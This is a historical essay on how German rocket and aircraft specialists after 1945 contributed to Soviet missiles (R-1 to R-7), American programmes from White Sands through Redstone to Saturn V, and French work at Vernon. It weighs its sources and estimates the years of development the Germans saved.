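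The Germans planned to steer this missile by swivelling the combustion chamber instead of putting graphite vanes in the exhaust. Returnees later told Western intelligence that the Soviets had cut the payload by 30 per cent during the project. The Germans guessed from this that the payload was a nuclear warhead. Ustinov writes that the ministry stopped both the R-14 and the R-15 because they were too bulky and left too many problems unsolved in aerodynamics, stability and propellant feed. The Germans had doubted from the start that the R-15 was practical.

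The Soviet Union made more direct use of the Germans' instruments. The Germans built a series of simulators, which imitate a missile's motion so that engineers can test its control system on the ground. An institute could use a good simulator without trusting the Germans with its plans. Ustinov notes that NII-88 was using several of them, along with a balance for measuring the forces on models in a wind tunnel. The Germans also made fuel gauges, pressure gauges, a thrust sensor and a gyroscope. In 1950 they made a guidance system for the V-2 with radio correction, which was still being tested in an aircraft when Ustinov wrote.

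### The island

The armaments ministry had decided to keep the Germans apart before it moved them. An order of 31 August 1946 created Branch No. 1 of NII-88 on Gorodomlya to employ German engineers in isolation from the institute's other work. The island housed 96 specialists at the start of 1948 and, a year later, all but two of the ministry's 172.

The island had a guarded barbed-wire fence and, later, a tennis court. Melting ice could cut it off altogether for a few weeks each spring. The branch had an electronics laboratory, a wind tunnel and a stand for firing engines. Its salaries came to about half a million roubles a month, enough to pay some 500 average Russian engineers. But according to Zak, the branch could not set up a network of suppliers outside the island. Peenemünde had relied on such suppliers for much of the missile. By isolating the Germans, the Soviet Union kept them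 from rebuilding the organisation that had made them productive.

Information went only one way. Commissions came to the island in July, August and October 1949 to inspect the R-14, took the drawings away and sent back questions. The Germans never found out what happened to their answers. Ustinov told Beria in 1951 that the Germans' "long detachment from modern achievements" had made them less effective, and that they now gave no substantial aid. He did not mention that his own ministry had isolated them. His report is good evidence that the Germans had become less useful by 1951, but they might have stayed useful for longer if they had worked in a laboratory in Moscow.

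Chertok and Zak disagree about why the Soviet government paid the Germans so much but withheld information they needed. Chertok suspected that Korolev did not want a rival. Zak finds this naive, since Ustinov could simply have ordered Korolev to work under Gröttrup, and Korolev did at times have to serve under men he considered rivals. Zak blames distrust of foreigners, which Stalin's campaign against admiration for the West had made much worse by 1949. He thinks Ustinov wanted the Germans as tutors and as a second opinion on Korolev's designs. Using them as a second opinion fits Harrison's description of Soviet weapons research, in which the state normally made design bureaus compete. It also explains why the Germans received Korolev's R-3 requirement without knowing it was his.

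Mick found that German specialists throughout the Soviet Union had little say in what they worked on unless a powerful Soviet patron backed them. Soviet experts could at least help set technical targets. Gröttrup had no patron who would back him against Korolev.

From 1950 young Soviet engineers moved to the island to work beside the Germans, and Gröttrup called himself a "walking dictionary". That December a deputy minister asked the branch to develop a short-range missile that used nitric acid. Gröttrup refused, saying it endangered health, though he and his colleagues had already been looking for a diplomatic way out of missile work. Hoch agreed to replace him, but most of the team sided with Gröttrup. Four days later the authorities moved Hoch and five others to an anti-aircraft missile project in Moscow.

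The Germans at Glushko's bureau went home by the end of 1950. Twenty of the least qualified people on the island followed in June 1951, and most of the rest in June 1952. Gröttrup crossed the border on 28 November 1953. Twelve electronics experts stayed behind with offers of five-year contracts in Moscow. The NSA history dates the departure of the last guidance specialists to 1956 at the earliest and attributes the delay to special problems the Soviets were having with guidance. If so, German knowledge stayed useful longest in that field. But some of these specialists had also worked on secret Soviet projects, and the government would also have had reason to keep them if it feared leaks.

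### What may have reached the R-2, R-5 and R-7

The best-documented German influence on later Soviet missiles is in their engines. In Germany, Glushko found a report on early German attempts to increase the thrust of the V-2 engine. Starting from its results, Soviet engineers and German specialists studied how to raise the thrust from 25 to 32 tonnes without greatly changing the design. According to Rakhmanin, Glushko later used the results of this study for the engines of the R-2, R-3 and R-5. Rakhmanin wrote his history to refute exaggerated German claims, so his admission carries weight. However, the study began with a written report and took place before the removals.

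Whether the R-2's detachable warhead came from the Germans is less certain. They proposed one first, and Korolev's team had read their proposal, but engineers in any country could see that the V-2 wasted effort by carrying its empty body all the way to the target. It is also unclear how much the Soviet use of load-bearing tanks owed to the Germans. The R-5, which first flew in 1953, had two such tanks, as the German R-10 would have had. But Korolev had wanted two for the R-2 as well, until he decided in 1947 to put the oxygen tank inside a casing, as in the V-2. Both groups had the idea, and the German work may have encouraged Korolev to return to it.

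The dispute is mainly about the R-7, the intercontinental missile that first flew its full course in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. Olaf Przybilski of the Technical University of Dresden points to its shape as evidence of German influence. The R-7 has four boosters that taper towards the top, and Korolev's later Moon rocket, the N1, was also conical. Gröttrup's team had proposed cones in 1949, and Korolev came to the island that October to look at them. Zak notes that no Russian source has confirmed the connection. The R-7's boosters also lean inwards and push on the central core at their tips, which is a reason to taper them independent of Gröttrup's work.

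Most of what made the R-7 work has no counterpart in the German designs. Its boosters and core all fire at lift-off, so no engine has to start in flight. Mikhail Tikhonravov's group at a military institute had studied such clusters since the late 1940s. Tikhonravov had also reviewed the R-10 in 1947, so he knew at least some of the German work. Each of the R-7's five main engines burns kerosene instead of alcohol and has one turbopump feeding four combustion chambers. Glushko had earlier tried to enlarge the V-2 engine into one with a single big chamber, the RD-110, but had abandoned it. The German R-14 would also have needed a single very large chamber.

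Some German authors say that the Germans at Khimki helped develop two experimental engines that led towards the RD-110. RussianSpaceWeb traces the technical details in their account to one Russian publication, which does not credit the Germans. One of the two engines dates from 1949, after Glushko's bureau had stopped letting its Germans see the whole project. Even if the claim is right, the two engines belonged to a line of development that led away from the R-7's engines.

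The one feature the R-7 shares with the R-14 is steering by swivelling chambers. On the R-7 these are small extra chambers beside the main ones. They could be an improvement on the German proposal, or just another way to replace vanes, which everyone knew reduced thrust.

### Who was in a position to know

| Witness | Verdict on the Germans | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Ustinov, 1951 | considerable help at first, nothing substantial by 1951 | German and Soviet work |
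| NSA | put the Soviet Union years ahead | largely the accounts of returnees |
| Chertok | the R-7 had no "birth marks" of German technology | Soviet work and much of the German |
| Albring | "supported and helped"; Sputnik's rocket was Soviet | German work only |
| Przybilski | the R-7 and N1 resemble German designs | historical research decades later |

Ustinov was writing a secret report to a dangerous man, so he had no reader to impress with Soviet originality. But he had to defend his decision, made in April 1950, to phase out missile design on the island. The government had also decided in September 1951, a month before he wrote, to send the Germans home. It suited him to report that the Germans had been useful and that he no longer needed them. His praise for their early work is probably more reliable than his claim that he no longer needed them, because he gained less from it.

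The NSA's conclusion gives the Germans more credit than any other government's. It is hard to test because the agency does not give a number of years or separate the engineers' help from that of captured missiles and papers. Its account of the design projects relies on what returnees knew, and it repeatedly qualifies its statements with "so far as the Germans were aware". Their knowledge was uneven. Their figures for the R-14 closely match Ustinov's, but they gave the R-15 a range of more than 3,700 miles, about twice what he reported. The agency admits that the Germans' isolation makes it impossible to clearly separate German from Soviet work.

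American and British intelligence questioned apparently every returnee. One of the reports, the CIA's *Rocket and Aircraft Development at Branch No. 1, Institute 88, Gorodomlya Island*, carries a printed warning that the appraisal of its content is tentative. In August 1952 American, British and Canadian officers met at Wright Field in Ohio to consider the returnees' accounts. The panel estimated that by 1958 the Soviet Union might be able to hit any part of the United States with an 8,000-pound warhead, if its government gave the work high priority. A representative of the company that would build the American Atlas missile called this "highly optimistic", and the meeting ended without much alarm.

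The panel's estimate turned out to be close, but the returnees had described engines and studies from the island and had no intercontinental missile plan to report. The Soviet government did not approve the R-7 until 1954, after Gröttrup had left.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had an intercontinental missile. As Western intelligence confirmed this, a NATO official reportedly exclaimed, "We captured wrong Germans," according to Zak. Another CIA report describes a similar reaction to an earlier Soviet success in the air, which Germans attributed to foreign engineers. People who already believed that the Soviet Union could not build such things would naturally suspect that Germans were responsible for the new missile, and then for Sputnik.

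Chertok had the opposite temptation, to play down the German contribution, because he was a senior engineer in the programme whose originality was in question. He also published his memoirs in the 1990s, decades after the events. Asif Siddiqi, the historian who edited the English edition, considers them an extraordinarily rich resource and credits Chertok with a historian's perspective (Siddiqi, *The Chertok Memoirs*). Chertok's treatment of individual Germans gives this view some support. He describes how Magnus and Hoch solved a problem that his own colleagues had failed to solve, and he thought Hoch could have become a Soviet chief designer if he had not died early. A writer who only wanted to belittle the Germans would have left this out. Chertok's denial also concerns only the R-7, and he never claimed that the R-1 was free of German technology.

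Werner Albring, who led the aerodynamics work on the island, calls the rocket that launched Sputnik a genuine Soviet development in his memoir, *Gorodomlya Island*, although he could have claimed a share of the credit. He finished the memoir in 1988 in East Germany, where the press had treated any talk of German help as an insult to the Russians, but published it only in 1991, after censorship had ended. Nobody had told him what happened to his designs, so he was inferring this from having had no part in the later work. The inference is fair, but it doesn't rule out that Korolev used some of his designs.

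Others think he was too modest. Irina Suslina, who earned her doctorate under Albring in Dresden, gained access to the island's archive in about 2006 and found extensive records of the German projects. The editor of the English edition believes her findings reveal more about the German contribution. The historian Matthias Uhl, author of *Stalins V-2* (2001), also gives the Germans more credit than Russian memoirs do. The island's papers can show that the Germans did serious work and handed it over. But to show that Korolev's designers used a particular idea, a historian would also need to find the German drawing or calculation in the designers' own working papers.

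*От бомбы к луннику 1946–1972* (2023), a popular history in Russian by Taras, makes the boldest claim, that Korolev succeeded by copying and developing the work of two German groups, von Braun's and Gröttrup's. But von Braun's group was in America, so whatever Korolev took from it came from missiles, drawings and people it had left behind. Even if the claim were correct, much of the credit would belong to captured hardware and documents.

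### An estimate of the years saved

The 177 German rocket specialists whom the Soviets took to the Soviet Union in 1946 probably saved at most a year on the R-1, and possibly no time at all. By then Soviet engineers had the restored drawings, a dozen assembled missiles and up to fifteen months of training in Thuringia. The Germans' help in 1947 almost certainly improved the first launches. But finding substitute materials and teaching factories to use them took up much of the time until 1950, and the Germans could do little to speed up that work.

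The time saved is larger if it includes the work of the thousands of Germans in Thuringia. Without them, Soviet engineers would still have had wreckage, parts and the papers from Prague. These engineers had correctly calculated the V-2's thrust from fragments in 1944, and their test crews needed only a few demonstrations. But they would have lacked the toolmakers, the production engineers and the German firms that supplied missing instruments, and would have had to restore the drawings in a country with ruined factories. A reasonable estimate is that German personnel in Thuringia and the Soviet Union together saved one to three years on the R-1, though this is a judgement from the evidence and cannot be measured. The NSA's "years" fits the upper part of that range, or a longer period if the agency also counted the hardware and documents.

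Without German help, the R-7 would have been delayed less than the R-1. Its size depended on the weight of a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union announced its first test of one in August 1953. If Soviet industry had mastered the R-1 two years later than it did, it might have caught up while waiting to learn the bomb's weight, or it might have started the R-7 with weaker engines and fewer trained people. German help seems to have saved between zero and two years on the R-7, with most of any saving coming from the work in Thuringia.

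## What the Germans did for American missiles and space flight, 1945 to 1969

In 1950 the Soviet army had a copy of the V-2 in service. But von Braun's group in America, which included most of the V-2's leading designers, was only starting on a missile of its own. The US Army had kept the group at Fort Bliss, a base in El Paso, Texas, for more than four years without giving it a major project.

### Firing captured missiles in New Mexico

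In 1945 von Braun insisted that the Army transfer at least 520 people. He then helped cut the list to 127 and made sure that they were a cross-section of his organisation, according to *Power to Explore* (2023), NASA's history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, where the group ended up. At Fort Bliss they lived in converted barracks behind a fence and could leave only with an American escort. The isolation made them more of a team than they had been in Germany. The Army had preserved the shared know-how that Harrison considers hardest to transfer, but made little use of it for several years.

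The group's first task was to help fire V-2s at White Sands, a new Army range in the New Mexico desert. The captured parts had come from Germany by ship, train and truck, and lay jumbled in the open. General Electric prepared and launched the missiles under Hermes, its missile contract with the Army. The Germans assisted, but the company needed them less as its own crews gained experience, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The First Launch of a V-2 Rocket From America* (2021). Their main job was Hermes II, an experimental cruise missile that was meant to launch on top of a V-2 and then fly on a ramjet, an engine that uses its forward speed to compress incoming air. The Army never put the missile into service.

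NASA counts 45 successes in 68 V-2 launches, though other counts of the launches range from 64 to more than 70. On the first flight, on 16 April 1946, one of the vanes in the exhaust broke, and the crew shut off the engine by radio after 19 seconds. Crews then began X-raying the vanes and testing them under load, and no later missile showed signs of the same failure, according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020). The second missile to fly reached an altitude of 70 miles on 10 May.

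Recovering instruments was harder, because a missile that came down whole hit the desert so fast that it left a crater and metal shards. The crews learned to blow off the nose with four pounds of TNT during the descent, so the body lost its streamlined shape and tumbled down more slowly. In June 1951 a short circuit set off the charge when the missile was about six inches off the ground. Earlier, in May 1947, a missile with a faulty gyroscope had flown south and landed a mile and a half beyond the Mexican city of Juárez, narrowly missing a store of mining explosives, and the Army suspended firings until it had a better safety system.

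American crews learned from these firings how to assemble, fuel and track a large missile, collect data from it by radio and stop it if it strayed. University and Navy scientists used the flights to study cosmic rays and the Sun's ultraviolet light. But operating the V-2 taught the crews little about designing a missile. The closest thing to a new vehicle was Bumper, a V-2 with Caltech's WAC Corporal research rocket on top, which reached a record altitude of 250 miles.

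The Germans built so little mainly because no one had ordered anything bigger. They advised the Army, the Navy and companies on other people's projects. In 1949 the commander of Fort Bliss refused to let the rocket work expand, and a shortage of money forced the Army to cancel research projects. Americans had the same trouble, as when the Air Force stopped funding the aircraft company Convair's study of a long-range ballistic missile in 1947.

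### Specialists in aircraft, medicine and electronics

The rocket group were only about a fifth of the 642 specialists who had come to America by the end of 1952. Many of the others joined laboratories that already had work for them, and some of the most valuable German knowledge in their fields reached America before they did.

On 10 May 1945 George Schairer, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist, wrote home from Völkenrode, a hidden aeronautical research centre in Germany. He had learned there that sweeping a wing back lets an aircraft fly closer to the speed of sound before drag rises sharply. The drag depends mainly on the speed of the air crossing the wing at right angles. In the simplest theory, this is the aircraft's speed multiplied by the cosine of the sweep angle. For a sweep of 35 degrees the cosine is 0.82, so the aircraft could in principle fly about 22 per cent faster before reaching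 the same limit. Boeing gave its B-47 bomber this sweep. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that North American Aviation accepted a six-month delay to do the same for its P-86 fighter.

American researchers at Langley Field in Virginia were already studying swept wings in secret. Boeing's Schairer was convinced by German test data and by a conversation between Theodore von Kármán, an adviser to the Army Air Forces, and Adolf Busemann, the scientific director at Völkenrode. Boeing got what it needed from a visit and a set of documents more than two months before Overcast began, and did not have to wait for Busemann, who later came to America.

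The German recruits helped American research. When a wind tunnel at Wright Field in Ohio malfunctioned, a German specialist soon had it working perfectly, which overcame much of the American staff's reluctance to use the newcomers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our German Scientists* (2016) reports that Harold Watson, the colonel who had led the search for German aircraft, said in 1981 that what was brought from Germany had moved American research ahead by four and a half to five years. His estimate covers aircraft and documents as well as people, and he was judging his own operation.

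In medicine, Hubertus Strughold worked on space suits and life-support systems. In June 1948 he put a rhesus monkey named Albert in the pressurised nose of a V-2, according to Jay Watkins's 2014 review of Jacobsen's *Operation Paperclip* in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The animal flights at White Sands depended on both German missiles and the Air Force's existing Aero-Medical Laboratory.

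The Army's electronics laboratories at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey employed at least 50 Paperclip specialists between 1947 and 1962. Hagmann points out that many American physicists had left government work after the war and universities were not producing enough graduates to replace them. So the recruits partly filled a labour shortage, though some also brought a great deal of knowledge that nobody else had. Hans Ziegler applied solar cells to satellites. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist, left Fort Monmouth for a private company, where in 1959 he devised a way to isolate components electrically on one piece of semiconductor, an important step towards the integrated circuit.

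### North American's study of the V-2 engine

North American, the company that had given its fighter swept wings, also worked on the V-2 engine. It had shrunk from 100,000 employees to 6,500 in about two months at the end of the war and needed new business. Its managers hired William Bollay, a Navy engine specialist, to build a research laboratory. His group began by working with small rocket motors in the company car park, where a bulldozer blade shielded the engineers from explosions.

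In 1946 Bollay proposed to start from the German engine and work in stages, as the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* describes. First his engineers would refurbish and test complete V-2 engines, two of which the government supplied. Next they would redesign the engine for American materials and manufacturing methods. In a third phase, added in 1947, they would design a new engine that kept only the useful features of the German one. Lieutenant Colonel Edward Hall, who funded the work for the Air Force, said of the V-2 engine, "When we took it apart, we decided that was no way to go."

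The company also consulted von Braun and several of his colleagues, and hired Dieter Huzel, a former test engineer at Peenemünde, to design test facilities. McCutcheon reports that the Germans suggested a device that shut an engine down when it started to burn roughly, which saved many combustion chambers. Walther Riedel, another of the Germans, helped stop violent pressure surges at ignition.

The most important change was to replace the eighteen injector cups with the single flat injector that Peenemünde had never perfected. The cups had acted as preliminary burners, and without them combustion was unstable at North American, as it had been at Peenemünde. No German could tell the American engineers how to fix this. In their first version, two streams of fuel struck one stream of oxygen. They eventually drilled the holes so that fuel streams struck each other in pairs and oxygen streams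 did the same, and by March 1951 they had the instability under control.

They also made expensive mistakes. In March 1950 the company invited important visitors to watch the first firing of the new combustion chamber, and it exploded. Even though the company had drawings and consultants, a designer had made the dome above the injector from mild steel, which turns brittle at the temperature of liquid oxygen.

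The finished engine weighed 669 kg, compared with 1,127 kg for the V-2 engine, and produced a third more thrust. Its successors used less and less of the German design.

| Engine | Thrust | Kept from the V-2 | Changed | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 | 25 tonnes | | | V-2 |
| North American, 1950 | 34 tonnes | alcohol fuel, double-walled chamber, peroxide steam for the pumps | single injector, cylindrical chamber, simpler pumps | Redstone |
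| North American's next engine | 54 tonnes, later 61 | alcohol at first | chamber made of thin tubes, pumps driven by burning some of the propellant | basis for Atlas, Thor, Jupiter and Saturn I engines |

The idea for the tube chamber came from an engineer at Reaction Motors, an American firm that grew out of an amateur rocket society. After these changes, little of the V-2 engine remained except its general arrangement.

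The company got less use out of the German missile plans than out of the engine. Bollay had intended to put the engine in a winged version of the V-2 that the Germans had designed late in the war, but wind-tunnel tests showed that the missile would be unstable at high speed. The Air Force then kept asking for more range, and the project became Navaho, a large ramjet cruise missile. The Air Force cancelled Navaho in 1957 in favour of ballistic missiles, but by then the engines were already in use elsewhere.

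This is the best American example of how much a recipient can get from hardware and documents, although it is not a pure test because Germans also gave advice. North American could use what it received because it had experienced engineers, wind tunnels and a customer. The company and the Air Force spent about $2.5 million on test facilities. The German advisers shortened the work, perhaps by months, but testing still took two years after the first complete designs, which suggests that advice could not have replaced the work.

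### Redstone and the Huntsville method

In 1950 the Army moved von Braun's group to Redstone Arsenal, a former munitions site at Huntsville, Alabama, and within months gave it a missile to build. The Army first wanted a range of 500 miles, but the finished missile, the Redstone, carried a much heavier nuclear warhead about 200 miles. Because the Army insisted on existing components where possible, some of the Germans regarded the Redstone as one more redesign of the V-2. Its engine, which the Army ordered from the aircraft company North American in March 1951, was an improved version of the one the Germans had designed for the V-2.

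The Korean War, which began in June 1950, made the Soviet threat more credible, and the draft sent Huntsville young Americans with engineering degrees, several of whom later ran large parts of the space programme. But the war also took money from missile development. The Army ended Hermes and cut the Redstone budget, which encouraged the group to make things itself. When a company asked $75,000 for an engine test stand, Karl Heimburg, who ran the test laboratory, had his own people build one for $1,000 in materials, not counting their wages.

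Von Braun's engineers designed, built and tested missiles at one site, as they had at Peenemünde. Library of Social Science quotes Gerhard Reisig, one of the Germans, as saying that they "more or less continued Peenemünde" in America. The Army called this the arsenal system and had used it since the nineteenth century at Harper's Ferry in West Virginia, so the Germans joined an institution that already worked their way. The Army had little choice but to use it for Redstone, because no company answered the first request for bids. The Huntsville team built the first 17 missiles and trained Chrysler's staff before turning production over to the company.

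The engineers tested parts until they failed and preferred sturdy designs they understood. The Army wanted Redstone to work more than 90 per cent of the time. Kurt Debus, who ran launches, therefore sorted parts into those whose job another part could take over and those whose failure would destroy the missile. The second group makes high reliability difficult, because a missile with 100 such parts, each of which works 99.9 per cent of the time, will succeed on only about 90 per cent of its flights.

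Each laboratory was responsible for any problem in its specialty, even if no one had assigned it. Managers sent von Braun a page of notes every week, and he circulated them with his comments in the margins. He also made it safe to admit mistakes. When an engineer confessed that a last-minute adjustment had sent a Redstone out of control, von Braun brought him a bottle of champagne.

The Air Force, by contrast, had few development shops and relied on aircraft companies to design and build its missiles, under much lighter supervision. This difference caused friction after NASA took over von Braun's group in 1960. When NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the group's new home in Huntsville, replaced the Air Force as supervisor of the Centaur rocket, it assigned 140 people to a contract that eight Air Force officials had handled. One contractor, complaining about the closer supervision, said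 the Air Force was "not in your pants all the time."

The aircraft industry's trade association had called the arsenal system "hopelessly outmoded". Heimburg said the companies objected because they disliked a customer who knew what things cost, and he claimed that they quoted three times the proper price. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The system suited missiles built in small numbers, where a single bad part could destroy the vehicle, but it could not handle the workload of the Moon programme. Marshall's annual budget rose from $377 million in 1961 to $1.07 billion in 1963, and its laboratories could no longer coordinate everything among themselves. Von Braun set up stronger project offices and gave much more work to contractors. In 1964 he brought in more than a dozen Air Force officers with experience of large missile projects, and an Air Force general took charge of the project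 offices.

### The missiles that Americans led

The main American intercontinental missiles came from outside Huntsville. Karel Bossart, a Belgian-born engineer at Convair, had the idea for Atlas and produced a design in 1951. It would have stood 160 feet tall, weighed about 300 tonnes and used the Navaho engines that North American was developing. Lighter hydrogen bombs later let Convair make the missile much smaller. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that Atlas and Douglas's shorter-range Thor did not use V-2 technology as such. That is fair for the missiles as a whole, but their engines descended from North American's study of the V-2 engine.

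Titan, a second intercontinental missile, was built by the Martin company and had very similar engines from Aerojet, which the Caltech rocket group had founded in 1942. A Martin executive recalled that contacts first made with the Germans at Fort Bliss continued during the Titan work, but he did not name a component that came from them. Minuteman, which entered service in 1962, burned solid fuel. Solid fuel needs no pumps and can stay ready in a silo for years, so the V-2's liquid-fuelled engine was of little use to Minuteman's designers.

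Caltech's group, by then the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, developed the Corporal missile for the Army in parallel with the Germans' work. Corporal first flew in 1947, six years before Redstone, and used different propellants from the V-2. The laboratory then developed the solid-fuelled Sergeant. The laboratory's missile work had begun before any V-2 reached America, so the Army would have had guided ballistic missiles without von Braun's group, although smaller ones.

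Von Braun's group in Huntsville helped solve a problem common to all long-range missiles. A warhead returning from space gets hot enough to burn up. In 1951 H. Julian Allen, an American aerodynamicist, showed mathematically that a blunt nose would send most of the heat into the surrounding air. The Air Force wanted the nose to absorb the rest. Von Braun's group preferred a covering that would melt and peel away, carrying the heat with it, and tested this on Jupiter-C, a lengthened Redstone with small upper stages. Melting covers became the preferred method because they got rid of more heat and allowed better accuracy.

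The German engineers probably brought forward the first American intercontinental missile by a year at most. The V-2 hardware may have saved more time, because North American had used the V-2 engine as a starting point and already had engines in development when the Air Force finally wanted Atlas. Without the V-2 engine, American companies would have had to enlarge much smaller engines of their own.

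### Why the stronger team came second

The Soviet R-7 flew its full course in August 1957, and the American Atlas did so in November 1958. Von Braun's group could have done little to change this because it worked for the Army, not the Air Force. After the Air Force became independent in 1947, the government gave it authority over missiles with ranges of 1,000 miles or more and left shorter ones to the Army. In 1955 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson confirmed the Air Force's responsibility for intercontinental missiles. The Army still let its Germans develop Jupiter, which had a range of 1,500 miles, but even before Sputnik the Defense Department had restricted the Army to missiles with ranges of up to 200 miles.

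The Air Force was slow to use its authority. It had a large bomber force and bases close to the Soviet Union, and it put much of its missile effort into Navaho. It made its major push for ballistic missiles in 1954 and 1955, about the time the Soviet government approved the R-7. By then the Soviet Union had been building and improving large ballistic missiles for more than six years, with one organisation under Korolev in charge of most of them.

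The delay of the American satellite is a clearer case, since the team had nearly all the equipment it needed. In 1954 the Army proposed putting a satellite into orbit on a Redstone with added upper stages, and the Navy joined the plan. In August 1955 a Defense Department panel instead chose Vanguard, a Navy research laboratory's project. Some people suspected that officials did not want a German team to launch the first American satellite, but NASA reports this only as a suspicion.

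On 20 September 1956 the Army launched its first Jupiter-C, with a dummy fourth stage. The Defense Department sent observers to make sure that von Braun's group did not put in a live stage and reach orbit "by accident". If the government had allowed the group to try, America might have had a satellite a year before Sputnik. Success was far from certain, since three of the six satellite launches the group attempted with this kind of rocket in 1958 failed.

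The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 changed the politics. Von Braun was dining with the incoming defence secretary when the news arrived, and told him that the group could launch a satellite in 60 days. Von Braun's commander suggested 90. The government gave permission in November, after the Soviets launched a second, much heavier satellite. Vanguard then exploded on its launch pad in December. The Army put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958, 84 days after receiving permission. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had built the satellite and supplied upper stages derived from the Sergeant missile. James Van Allen, a physicist in Iowa, contributed the instruments.

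Vanguard reached orbit on 17 March, so von Braun's group brought forward the first American satellite by about six weeks. Its rocket could have saved more than a year if the government had given permission in 1956. The group had the same expertise either way, so slow progress in the 1950s is poor evidence for the joke, made after Sputnik, that America had acquired the wrong Germans.

### Did Paperclip give America the Moon?

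The U.S. Army's *German Rocket Site Launches U.S. Space Program* quotes Ed Buckbee, an American whom von Braun's group trained, as saying that von Braun "made it possible for Americans to go to the moon and beat the Russians." Watkins credits von Braun and 120 other Germans with the Saturn V, the rocket that carried the astronauts.

Most of the people who did the work were American. When Marshall opened in July 1960, it had about 100 Germans and 4,570 Americans, so about 2 per cent of the staff were German. The staff grew to 7,740 by 1966, and with contractors the workforce peaked at more than 22,000. But the Germans held a large share of the senior posts. Von Braun was the director and Eberhard Rees his deputy. Other Germans ran the laboratories for guidance, testing and quality control. Arthur Rudolph managed the Saturn V programme, and Debus ran the launch centre in Florida. NASA had to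 raise its quota of top-grade posts from 260 to 290 to make room for the Germans it inherited from the Army.

The strongest evidence for the Germans' importance is their early start on a large rocket. They proposed one with 680 tonnes of thrust in 1957 and got money for it in August 1958, nearly three years before President Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing. The rocket, later called Saturn I, clustered eight engines descended from those of the Navaho missile. In April 1959 the Defense Department's research director ordered its cancellation because it had no military use, but the move to NASA saved it. When Kennedy asked for a landing by the end of the decade, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center already had a large rocket in development, test stands, and thousands of people who had worked together on earlier rockets.

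Von Braun also helped create the demand for space flight. He described a Moon voyage in a popular magazine in 1952 and later produced nearly 150 articles and speeches a year, with the help of two writers. It is hard to know how much this influenced Congress. Kennedy's reasons in 1961 were mainly political. He wanted a dramatic first in space to restore the American prestige that Soviet achievements had damaged. Without those achievements, he would have had less reason to pay for the rocket von Braun wanted.

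Americans outside Huntsville built most of the rest. Boeing made the Saturn V's first stage. Its five engines, each as powerful as the whole first stage of Saturn I, came from a design that North American's engine division had begun for the Air Force. North American also built the second stage and the spacecraft that carried the crew. The centre in Houston that managed the spacecraft and trained the astronauts grew out of a group of American aeronautical engineers at Langley.

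Two of the decisions that kept the programme on schedule went against the Germans' first preferences. Marshall had wanted to assemble the Moon ship in Earth orbit, which would have taken two Saturn V launches per mission. John Houbolt, an engineer at Langley, argued for sending a small, separate landing craft down from lunar orbit, which would need only one launch. Von Braun accepted this in June 1962, to the surprise of some of his staff, because he thought it gave the best chance of meeting the deadline. Marshall had also planned to fly the first stage alone before adding live upper stages. George Mueller, a NASA manager who had worked on Air Force missiles, insisted on testing the complete rocket from the first flight.

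That flight, in November 1967, succeeded. Reisig credited what critics called the group's over-engineering. Testing took up about half of the Saturn programme's labour and materials, which supports his view, but two engines in the second stage shut down early on the next flight. The group could afford this much testing only because of Kennedy's commitment. Robert Marshall, an engineer at the centre, said, "We threw money at problems."

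If the Germans had stayed in Europe, the United States could probably still have landed people on the Moon, because it had the money, the aircraft industry and several groups that could build large rockets. It would have had to create something like the Marshall Space Flight Center after 1961, or assign the job to an Air Force contractor team. That might have delayed the July 1969 landing by one to three years, past Kennedy's deadline. This estimate is uncertain because Sputnik might have led the Air Force to start a large rocket in 1958 if the Army had not. Most of the time the Germans saved would have come from the organisation that NASA took over in 1960, which they had spent ten years building in Huntsville with American money and an almost entirely American staff.

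## The same kind of experts in France, Britain, Argentina, India and Egypt, 1945 to 1970

People cite the American and Soviet cases because both countries succeeded, which makes these cases weak evidence for a general rule. If someone looks only at countries that succeeded, anything those countries share looks like a cause, a problem statisticians call selection on success. A fair test of whether hiring experts helps a country catch up has to include countries that hired similar people and gained little.

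Several smaller states hired German and Austrian weapons engineers after 1945. Some engineers worked on rockets and others on jet fighters, but they came from the same wartime industry, and their new employers all faced the problem of building a weapons capability with a few dozen foreign experts.

### A French laboratory without a missile

In June 1945 the American command promised France ten V-2s. The War Department withdrew the offer in February 1946, saying that parts were missing and would be expensive to make. The more important reasons were probably that the French government had Communist ministers and that Washington did not want to share the missile with anyone.

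The French army had crates of parts and could hire people, but had no complete missile. It gathered about 75 former Peenemünde staff at Riegel, near the Black Forest, and in 1947 began moving them to a new laboratory at Vernon, north-west of Paris. They included Karl-Heinz Bringer, who had led a group working on the V-2's propulsion. *Inauguration de la rue Karl-Heinz BRINGER* (Deuker, 2010) recounts that the British had hired him first and made him a new offer in the spring of 1946. He chose France because its terms were less restrictive.

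The French promised the Germans the same pay as their French counterparts, let them spend weekends in Paris and allowed their families to join them. Recruits also got extra monthly rations, including four kilograms of meat and fifteen litres of wine. Relations were awkward at first because the Germans knew more than the Frenchmen who supervised them. But the two nationalities worked in the same sections, which the Soviet Union had mostly prevented at Gorodomlya.

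Henri Moureu, a chemist who had examined V-2 wreckage in 1944, wanted to build and fire thirty V-2s. He had about three quarters of the parts but lacked much of the guidance equipment. He estimated the cost at about 1,500 million francs, including test sites, and did not expect flights before 1952. The army's chief of staff suspended the project in August 1947. Politicians thought the missile would soon be obsolete, and the money was going to the war in Indochina.

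Vernon still had project 4212, a larger missile with an engine producing 40 tonnes of thrust. Bringer had proposed such an engine in 1942 to von Braun, who turned it down because the V-2's design was already fixed. The French government cancelled project 4212 in 1949. By 1951 the recruitment would have looked like a failure, as some of the Germans were leaving because France had no ambitious programme for them.

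### Engines from Vernon

The laboratory also had a smaller project, a research rocket called Véronique. *50 YEARS OF ROCKET PROPULSION IN VERNON* (Rothmund, 1997) describes it as a very simple rocket that burned nitric acid with turpentine. It used pressurized gas to push the propellants into the combustion chamber, which required thick, heavy tanks but avoided the need for a turbopump, the source of some of the worst problems at Peenemünde. Using nitric acid also meant that launch crews didn't have to haul liquid oxygen across the Sahara. In October 1954 a Véronique reached 104 km with instruments devised by a French physicist and a German one.

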